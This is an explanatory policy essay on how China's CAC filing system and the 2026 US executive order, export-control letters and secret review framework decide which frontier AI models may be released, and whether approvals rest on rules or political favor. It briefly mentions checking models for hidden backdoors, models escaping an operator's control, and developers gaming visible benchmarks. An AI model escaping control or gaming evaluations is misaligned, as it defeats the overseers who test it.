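# Personal relationships versus rules in deciding frontier AI deployment

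## What is the difference between approval by rules and approval by relationship?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. For years the company that built one decided alone when to deploy it, meaning make it available to everyone or to a chosen group. By 2026 governments were also involved in that decision. In China a provider submits a public-facing AI service to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and waits for acceptance. In the United States officials review the strongest models before release under a framework they call voluntary. Their main stated worry is that these models can help attackers break into computer systems. Officials can decide by published rules or by the applicant's standing with people in government, and outsiders often cannot tell which they used.

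Suppose two companies, Northfield and Calder, finish models in the same month. Government testers find the models equally good at breaking into networks and the companies' safeguards equally strong. Officials clear Northfield's model in twelve days and Calder's in fifty-eight, because Northfield's chief executive can get the president on the phone. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, warned in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

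### When a filing or a voluntary review is a license

A license is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, whatever the permission is called. The definition in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the law on how US federal agencies reach decisions, includes approvals, registrations, memberships and any "other form of permission". For AI, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the fullest version as "approval regulation", in which the government legally clears a product for development, production and marketing. Its models are the US regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power.

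A filing is supposed to be something lighter. The clearest statement of the idea comes from a Chinese city's rules on the subject, the Guangzhou Municipal People's Government's *广州市行政备案管理办法* (2010). There a filing means that an agency collects papers about an activity and keeps them on record. The official checks that the papers are complete and in the right form, then issues a stamped receipt, on the spot or within three working days. Officials who stall a complete filing face discipline, and the rules forbid agencies to run a license under the name of a filing. (They bind the city's own agencies and not the CAC.)

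A filing becomes a license when the applicant has to wait for an answer. The European Union (2006), in the preamble to its Services Directive, a general law on permits for service businesses, recognized that permission can be implicit, arising from an authority's silence or from a duty to await acknowledgment of a declaration before starting work. A company that must hold back its product until officials reply to its filing has therefore applied for permission, not just notified the state. It also matters whether officials judge the product or only the paperwork. Scholars disagree about China's AI filings on both points. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang as saying that many firms now merely register, and Matt Sheehan as saying that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers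 in AI Governance* (2026), a 2025 national safety standard now serves as the benchmark for registering large models, which fits Sheehan's reading better.

A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice, even if no law at first stops a company from ignoring it. Under de facto licensing, officials describe a system as voluntary or as mere registration, but companies cannot in practice release a product until officials agree. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models rules out reading its review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explained how government purchasing could make the review compulsory anyway. An agency that buys AI might begin by giving bidders extra credit if their models have gone through the review, and later make the review a minimum condition. Contractors would then write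 the condition into their supply agreements, so it would reach even developers with no government contracts, through their customers. Tillipman's precedent is FedRAMP, the US security program for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to them, and only later got its own statute.

That is a forecast about AI, though a well-grounded one. A government can make voluntary review compulsory in practice sooner if it holds some other power over the company, such as export controls, and has shown that it will use it. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had already reached this point by August 2026. The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC, in a report headlined *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that it does not provide approvals for AI releases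 from private companies. In principle, the disagreement could be settled by seeing whether a company can release a model against officials' wishes and carry on as before, which would show that the review is voluntary. If no company dares to, or one does and regrets it, the White House's denial carries little weight.

### Rules, judgment and favor

Officials control approval, but that leaves open how they decide when to grant it. Writers on AI policy tend to divide the possibilities into rules and discretion, which misses the most important distinction.

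Under approval by published criteria, officials state in advance what an applicant must show and grant permission once the applicant shows it. US export controls worked this way for decades (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government kept its assessment methods classified but published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so a company could work out its own obligations. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but a developer can plan a training run to finish just below the threshold, or make a model far more capable afterwards with fine-tuning that adds little to the count.

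No list of criteria covers every case, so most licensing systems also rely on discretion, an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open. Used properly, discretion means making an expert judgment within a mandate and giving reasons for it. For example, an examiner may have to decide whether a company has protected its model "adequately" against theft. Two competent examiners might disagree about the same company without either showing favoritism.

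Discretion has its own weakness, because it can change overnight. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how US supervisors police discrimination by lenders, describes an example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau essentially stopped reviewing lending practices that harm a protected group without proven intent, by saying in a memo that it would no longer act on statistical evidence alone. It formally changed its regulations only later. The bureau was using its discretion for political ends, and lenders and borrowers had good reason to find this unsettling. But the memo set a general policy, so lenders did not need personal connections at the bureau to benefit from it.

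Approval is relationship-based when its outcome or speed depends on the applicant's relationship with the decision-maker as well as on what the applicant has built. Northfield's twelve days are one example, and a company waiting longer because its executives have annoyed someone is another. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) includes such delays among the dangers of any powerful AI regulator, which could "retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour".

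De Mooy doesn't separate discretion from relationships when she contrasts a proper governance process with discretion that "rests on relationships". Loose discretion makes favors easy but not inevitable. Analysts at an intelligence agency, for example, could apply a secret benchmark evenly to every company. A published rule can also allow favoritism, because the people who write it can favor a company. Suppose Northfield trained a model with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and drafters did it a favor by exempting every model trained with fewer than 3 × 10²⁶. Examiners who faithfully applied the law months later would exempt Northfield's model.

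The American framework has raised similar worries. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that under the June order, government agencies design the review with AI developers, and the order mentions no other group. In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the companies that had read the finished rules were the big ones, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published. Taking part in the design shows only that developers had an opportunity to influence the rules, but calling a system "rule-based" still settles very little until one knows who wrote them.

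### Five tests

Five questions are enough to place a licensing system, or a single decision within one.

1. Are the criteria public?
2. Who decides?
3. Does the decision-maker give written reasons?
4. Can the applicant appeal?
5. Would the result change if the applicants swapped names?

Most of this is ordinary administrative law. Under Section 1 (*Authorisations*) of the Services Directive, an authority's criteria must be objective, unambiguous and public in advance. It must decide by a deadline fixed beforehand, and if it misses that deadline, the applicant normally gets permission by default. It must give full reasons for a refusal, which the applicant can challenge before a court or another appeal body. De Mooy asks much the same of the American framework. RUSI, a British defense think tank, asks similar questions about the tiers of access to frontier models in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*: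 who sets them, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out.

The government can publish its criteria without publishing its tests. Tillipman defends confidential testing because she accepts that developers would game a benchmark almost at once if they could see its prompts and scoring. She objects to secret standards, which prevent a company from learning what level of capability triggers review. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the administration had still not released its framework. The order also does not define "trusted partner", its term for an organization that may use a frontier model before its general release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on that list as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

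The office that signs formally makes the decision, but the person who really decides may be whoever can change the signer's mind. The June order is an example. Officials had invited AI executives to an Oval Office signing, then called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. Tillipman quotes two legal scholars, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who called this "governance by phone call".

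Written reasons and appeals protect companies against unjust refusals, but do much less to prevent unjust approvals. Even the directive's strict section on authorisations does not require reasons for granting permission. That is sensible in ordinary cases, since a successful applicant has nothing to complain about. But favoritism in licensing often takes the form of a quick approval for a friend, which the authority does not have to explain.

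### Why the name swap decides the matter

Approval is relationship-based if changing the applicant's tie to the decision-maker, while holding fixed everything about the applicant that bears on the risk, would change the answer or when it comes. This comparison is a direct test for favors. Public criteria, a named decision-maker, reasons and appeals are safeguards that make favors riskier and easier to spot.

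Much depends on what goes into *x*. It should include a company's past accidents, the security of its servers and its honesty with inspectors, and all of these should stay with the file when the names are swapped. According to the preamble to the Services Directive, an authority may need to interview an applicant to judge its "personal integrity and suitability". So a company with a bad safety record can wait longer than a rival without being treated unfairly. Trust is harder to handle, because officials who talk to an executive every week learn things about the company that are relevant to risk and also come to like the executive. Nobody, including the officials, can cleanly separate that knowledge from the liking.

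The swap test has to be applied to both the enforcement and the drafting of a rule, because a rule can be tailored to one company. Under the 3 × 10²⁶ exemption, swapping the companies at the examiner's desk changes nothing, since any company with Northfield's training run would get the same result. Detecting the favor requires asking whether the legislators would have drawn the line there if Calder had been the company that needed it.

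No one can test whether a model would have been approved under another company's name, because each model receives one decision under one name. Waiting times are hard to compare because models differ, and the companies with the best access to politicians also tend to have the largest compliance departments and the best-organized files, which could explain faster approval. An official who helps a friend can cite a security reason and may sincerely believe it. Removing names before review would help in some industries, but so few companies build frontier models that an expert would probably recognize each from its test results. Researchers can look for indirect evidence by comparing many similar applicants or by tracking a company's approvals after its patron leaves office, but both methods need many cases, and there have been only a handful in frontier AI.

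The example of Northfield and Calder shows that good procedure can hide favoritism. Suppose their country has an exemplary law. It publishes the pass mark, makes a chief examiner responsible, sets a sixty-day limit, and gives any company that the examiner turns down written reasons and access to a tribunal. Both models beat the pass mark, and the chief examiner signs both approvals. But the president's office has asked for Northfield's file to be reviewed first, and the law doesn't cover the order of review. Calder is approved two days before the deadline, forty-six days after Northfield. Neither company receives reasons, because both were approved, and Calder has nothing to appeal. The country does very well on the first four tests, with a small doubt over who decides, but it fails the name swap outright. Forty-six days alone with customers is a large advantage in a market where rivals release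 new models every few months.

The case would be different if nobody had phoned, and Northfield was approved sooner because it sent its test logs in the examiners' format, while Calder took six weeks to convert its logs. The dates and letters would be the same as before. This time the swap would change nothing, because the logs that needed converting would stay with Calder's file. A journalist with every published document could not tell the two cases apart, but a record of who contacted the ministry, and when, might show the difference.

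Calder's lost weeks hurt Calder. Whether anyone else should care depends on what companies do once they understand how Northfield got its twelve days. They may put more or less effort into making models safe, and they may change whom they hire, what they say in public and how they release their products. The answer also depends on who ends up holding power, and over whom, when a phone call can settle which models reach the market.

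## How does China decide which AI models may be offered to the public?

China was the first country to put detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI, as Sheehan recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). The oldest of those rules let companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) after launch. Officials have since turned the filing (*bei'an*) into something much closer to a license, mostly without changing the text of the rules.

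### How a notice after launch became a wait before it

The filing system began with rules on recommendation algorithms. Sheehan traces these rules to the Communist Party's worry that the news app Toutiao, which ranked stories by algorithm, threatened its control over which stories reached readers. Four agencies signed the rules on the last day of 2021, and they took effect on March 1, 2022. Article 24 required providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to report the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and some other details within ten working days of starting the service. Providers could file after launch, so this was a duty to notify. Article 27 also required a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but didn't specify what that involved.

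Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first thirty filings, which the CAC published in August 2022. The public versions contained almost no information. Weibo, a social network, said it ranked trending searches by adding together search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction coefficient, which an outsider could have guessed. The filing website's instruction manual showed that the CAC also collected information it did not publish, including the name and source of every training data set and a security self-assessment, but apparently not the code. Officials might have struggled to understand the code anyway. In one reported meeting, staff of ByteDance, the company behind Toutiao, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

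Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, followed on January 10, 2023. They extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu, for example, has one filing for offering its ERNIE chatbot to consumers and another for supplying businesses.

On paper, the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, keep this approach. Article 17 requires a provider whose service has public-opinion or social-mobilization properties to carry out a security assessment and complete the filing laid down in the 2022 rules. Read literally, that means the form due ten working days after launch. But the CAC created a second, much harder filing for generative AI, which companies must get through before they launch. A Chinese lawyer told ChinaTalk, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

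### From the first form to acceptance

A Shanghai startup that has trained its own chatbot would begin with the old algorithm filing, which ChinaTalk's sources describe as largely a formality. If the public will not use the product, the process might end there.

Next the startup has to work out whether its chatbot needs a full filing or a lighter registration. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that sells help with these filings, a company needs the full filing if it trained its own model, changed the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of someone else's, or runs an open-source model independently. If its app only sends users' questions to a model that the CAC has already accepted, it can use the lighter registration with the local CAC office. The startup trained its own model, so it needs the full filing. An app that relies on an overseas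 model with no Chinese filing generally cannot use the lighter registration, and the full filing may require detailed technical evidence from the foreign developer.

The startup submits its file to the CAC office in its home province. The file includes a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. The startup must also be able to show where its training data came from, with licenses, contracts or collection records.

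The startup then creates test accounts for the provincial officials, who question the model themselves or, according to some lawyers, pay outside agencies to do it. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the startup adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. According to Sabio, a common cause of delay is that a safeguard described in the papers is missing or useless in the test version.

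No official document sets out what the testers ask. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers agreed that content control was the top priority. They disagreed on other points, including whether companies or officials start the large-model filing, and whether provincial offices test models or just forward the paperwork to Beijing.

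Once the central CAC accepts the filing, the startup receives a number, which it must display in the product along with the model's name. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analyzed more than 6,000 registry records and put the usual wait at two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for an app that uses an existing one, though individual cases can vary a great deal. A company has to finish its model before it can apply, so the whole wait delays the product's release in China.

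Later versions of the model seem to escape most of this. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which differ greatly in how they reason, share one "DeepSeek" entry, and that updates in general do not appear in the registry. Companies must arrange to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and Sabio lists a procedure for changing the details on file. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of November 20, records just one changed filing in two months, on a list that already had more than 1,100 services. Chinese developers must have updated far more models than that. The CAC appears to control who may offer a family of models, but to have much less control over each stronger version that follows. A system meant to catch dangerous new capabilities would need more control over the new versions than over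 who may offer them.

### What the security standard measures

The benchmark for the full filing is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation from a research center at Georgetown University. The committee behind the standard had issued a technical document in February 2024 and a draft of the standard that May, so older descriptions of the Chinese rules may rest on either. The main numbers in the final version are these:

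| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Types of safety risk in the standard | 31 |
| Blocked keywords | at least 10,000, with weekly updates |
| Test questions for generated content | at least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Questions that the model should refuse | at least 500 |
| Questions that the model should answer | at least 500 |
| Sampled outputs with none of the 31 risks | at least 90% |
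| Illegal or "unhealthy" material in a data source | no more than 5% |
| Manual check of training data | at least 4,000 random items for each type of data, 96% acceptable |

Political content gets the most attention. Eight of the 31 risks come under violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion and separatism to obscenity and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company's keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other fourteen risks have no such minimum.

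A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every awkward question. The 500 questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so the startup's chatbot has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include breaking into computer systems, designing weapons or escaping an operator's control. "Endangering national security" could perhaps cover some of this, but it is listed under forbidden content, next to harming the national image. Other provisions require companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models and defend against malicious inputs, which protects the service and its users. A company could meet every threshold in the table with a model that is extremely good at hacking. The American reviews of 2026, by contrast, began out of concern about such capabilities.

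The T in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and CSET's editors doubt how far officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. The filing process still gives it force, because officials can withhold acceptance from a company that ignores it. The drafting organizations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, which all have their own models to file, alongside universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Anyone can read the standard, whereas outsiders could not read the American framework in October. But a startup that had no part in the drafting has to meet thresholds that its largest rivals helped to set.

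### Registration or license?

Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan disagree about whether the filing amounts to a license, and they relied on different evidence. Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed to regulators' habit of withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

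The text of the rules supports Zhang's view, and so does the behavior of local governments, which encourage filings. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward for a filing from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and that dozens of cities offer similar one-time payments. Officials do not usually reward applications they intend to refuse. One of ChinaTalk's lawyers also pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again.

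That last point is weaker than it looks, because a company that is still adjusting its model after eight months has no permission to launch, even if it has never been formally rejected. The deciding question is whether the company could abandon the process and launch anyway. Sabio lists the possible consequences: official warnings, suspension of the AI function, removal of the app or website, and penalties under several other laws. In 2026 the CAC also made missing filings one of the targets of a national campaign against abuses in AI applications. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026), in its July newsletter *人工智能月刊*, reports that the first phase of the campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it does not show how many companies had skipped the filing, but it does show that the CAC is willing to act against products already on the market.

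Sheehan is right that the full filing is a de facto license for companies that build or alter models. Zhang's description fits the lighter registration much better, and that route has grown quickly. MLex reports the CAC's totals for 2025 in *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Yicai reports the mid-2026 totals in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

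| Date | Services with a full filing | Applications with a registration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not available | ChinaTalk |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | by subtraction, from MLex |
| June 30, 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications while the central CAC accepted 133 full filings, so most newcomers to the list now take the light route. Zhang can hardly have been describing this route, which had barely started in 2024. Her lawyers may have meant the old algorithm filing, or an early period when local offices were more relaxed. The light route also depends on the strict one, because a registered application has to call a model that has already been through the full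 process. If the CAC held back a model, every application that needed it would have to wait too.

It is hard to tell from the rising totals how strict the officials are. The CAC accepted more services between July and October 2026 than in the whole first half of the year, which could mean faster officials, an easier test or a longer queue. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, about 45 percent of which had completed the filing. That figure is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to offer them to the public, and some commercial developers may not have applied yet.

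### Where officials have room to choose

Officials have discretion over who must file at all. "Public opinion properties" has no numerical definition, and insiders told ChinaTalk that officials interpret the phrase broadly enough to include some products meant only for businesses. Officials also have discretion in borderline cases between the two routes. Sabio reports that an app that feeds a company's own documents to an accepted model can often use the lighter registration, "subject to the architecture and local CAC review". A local official can therefore decide whether a product goes through months of testing or a much easier procedure.

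Once a filing is under way, officials decide how hard to test the model and how many rounds of adjustment to require. Sabio knows of no guaranteed processing time and no public checklist that covers every province. Companies' experiences changed from one quarter to the next in 2024, according to Bit Wise. By then the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings, and one lawyer said it was considering limiting full tests to high-risk models. In August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The growth of the lighter registration process since then fits that promise.

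Local officials also have their own reasons to want models accepted. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80 percent of the models and applications in Qian's data, and local governments cite their totals as evidence of innovation. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026), for example, puts the capital's share of filed models at 30 percent. A provincial office may also be examining a company that a city government in the same province is funding. No one has shown that this makes the examiners lenient, and the central CAC still makes the final decision on full filings. But a well-connected local company could plausibly get a gentler first review this way, and a company without such backing would have no way to find out.

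The best-documented delay involves Apple. In February 2025 Apple and Alibaba announced a deal to bring AI features to iPhones in China. That June, The Standard's *Apple and Alibabas AI rollout in China delayed by Trumps trade war* republished a Financial Times report that their applications had stalled at the CAC. Two people familiar with the matter blamed rising tension between China and the United States. The CAC accepted Apple Intelligence for iPhones in July 2026 (Sellers, *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) describes a later registration for other devices, with a first release on iPhones planned for December. At least thirteen months passed between the reported stall and acceptance, while the process usually takes two to five months.

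If the two sources were right, Apple's case failed the name swap, because a Chinese phone maker with the same software would not have waited for relations with Washington to improve. The cause would be Apple's nationality, though, rather than an executive who had offended somebody. There is also an innocent explanation. The CAC accepted Apple Intelligence in a batch of seven services that run on the phone. These are harder to supervise than a chatbot on a company's servers, because a phone can generate text while offline. The new standard, which took effect only in November 2025, requires phones running such services to keep safety logs and fetch new keyword lists whenever they reconnect. The CAC may have held back the whole category until it had settled how to handle it. Both explanations fit the dates, and both could be partly true.

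### What changed in 2026

The regime has expanded over the past year, but its basic design has not changed. Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions, came into force in July. The law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, had considered the Chinese system to have broadly taken shape once those rules were adopted. The CAC accepted one service of this kind in September or October, along with three more that run on phones.

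A larger change, a general AI law, is still only planned. China's economic planning agency, which does not run the filing system, said in July that it would speed up work on the law, according to Merits & Tree. The law might put the requirement to wait for acceptance into writing and might set a deadline for officials. It could also close the largest gaps in the present system by covering updates made after the first public launch, and by covering hacking and other dangerous capabilities.

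### Why nobody can count the favors

Of the five tests for telling rules from relationships, China does best on public criteria. A startup can read the thresholds, build its own question banks and get a fair idea of whether it is ready. It cannot see the officials' own questions, but the usual argument for keeping tests confidential applies here. The lack of a public nationwide checklist is harder to defend.

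The central CAC formally accepts a filing, but the province may have settled the outcome months earlier. Applicants learn the reasons informally, as a series of things to fix, and the public never learns them. The question of appeal rarely comes up, because there is no refusal to appeal against. Companies filing a large model also lack the protection of the short deadline that applies to ordinary filings in Guangzhou.

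The most important test is whether the same application would get the same treatment under a different company's name, and the registry gives researchers very little evidence for this. The CAC publishes only successful filings. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiles everything the agency had released on 3,739 generative AI tools by April 2025, under both the old filing and the new one. Each record has an acceptance date, an owner, a province and sometimes a short description. The records don't include submission dates or the number of testing rounds, so outsiders can't calculate how long any company waited.

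Trivium roughly estimates that bodies with ties to the state held about 22 percent of those tools, counting Huawei and ByteDance as private. Without the state's share of applications, that figure can't show whether officials play favorites, and even that share would not help much. Companies can keep trying until they pass or give up, so officials can favor one company without rejecting its rival. They can accept the favored company after two months and the rival after five, and the CAC's notices will list both as successful filings.

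## What powers has the US government used to hold back or release AI models?

No US law requires a company to get a permit before it releases an AI model, so American officials have no equivalent of the filing that the CAC can accept or leave pending. They still held models back in 2026, using export-control law, informal requests, and an executive order that invites companies to submit their strongest models for review. Companies can legally decline the requests and the invitation, but they must comply with export controls. Since June, American developers have known that officials are willing to apply those controls to a model.

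### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it is about defending computer systems. Agencies have to harden their own networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The part about releasing models is also meant to help defenders by giving them a head start, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first.

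The process begins with a classified benchmark that tests a model's cyber capabilities. Three departments develop it: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.

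A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The company and the government then choose together which trusted partners will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners and no date for public release, so a developer could follow every step and still not know when it can launch. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut "the AI industry's latest victory", but it shortened only the stage before release to trusted partners.

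The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short. The scheme's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. De Mooy argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified score, should only be a first screen. She wants officials to also consider other kinds of dangerous capabilities, changes made after training, and the company's release plans.

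The order also moved the work to different people. The Commerce Department had been testing models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Under the order, Commerce is only one of the departments to be consulted, through its standards agency. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked why the department's AI testing center, CAISI, had no role, a spokesperson declined to answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the older agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either, but the decisive judgment now belongs to an intelligence agency, which routinely classifies its work.

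That agency is also a potential customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to give agency staff broad access to the most advanced models. A reviewer that wants to use a model has a reason to approve it quickly and some leverage over the terms on which the company supplies it.

The order's section on model releases ends by disclaiming mandatory licensing and any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the president could not have created such a system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic. The Center for American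 Progress called the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. They went against its spirit, but a government lawyer could fairly reply that Commerce had acted under a different law.

### How export controls reach a model

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology out of the country. Officials normally do this through a public list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

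Officials still had a faster method, the "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular export. On June 12 Anthropic received such a letter about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered both sending the models outside the United States and releasing them to a foreign national. The regulations call such a release a "deemed export" when it happens on American soil. For example, if a company in Seattle shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the company as if it had shipped them to Brazil.

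The letter barred access for foreign nationals wherever they were, so it could force a worldwide shutdown without ordering one. Anthropic could have blocked users in other countries by their internet addresses, but that would not have stopped a foreign student in Ohio or the foreign employees of an American bank that had bought access for its whole staff. Online services usually know roughly where their users are but not their citizenship. The only quick way to be sure of complying was to switch the models off for everyone, including Americans, and Anthropic did so.

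The department's authority to do this is doubtful. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

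A more basic problem is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The essay's best guess is that the government would cite distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the danger. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backward from the version of a program that a computer runs to its source code, yet the regulations don't count sharing that version as a deemed export. The analogy is good on the law but weaker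 on the facts, because reverse engineering is slow and inefficient, while Anthropic's own warnings suggest that distillation works rather well.

Another legal route is the president's emergency economic powers, the basis for most sanctions. These powers can cover services, and the Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based ones, but Congress has barred using them against "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology when they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item, but the June letter targeted the models as a whole. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that using a model is not a release.

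Anthropic did not wait for a court ruling, and access was restored only after weeks of negotiation with the administration, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An order with a shaky legal basis can still be very effective when challenging it takes months longer than complying.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review. On August 3 the White House announced that they had finished, but it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

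The next day the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been finished. Companies that officials had not invited remained uninformed, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

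Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The access, storage and logging rules mostly protect the developer's secrets, which the order had also asked for. They don't specify what a developer must do if testers find something alarming just before the review ends, or whether officials can ask for more time.

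Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on August 5, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. 高 describes a wider exemption, with presidential advisers telling the companies that this round of testing would not cover open-weight models at all. The difference could matter a great deal to a company planning an expensive open model. The exemption might not last, though, because The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering including open models.

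The exemption for open models looks backward on security grounds. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so review before release matters more for open models. Export controls are a poor substitute once the weights are out, because the regulations exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely.

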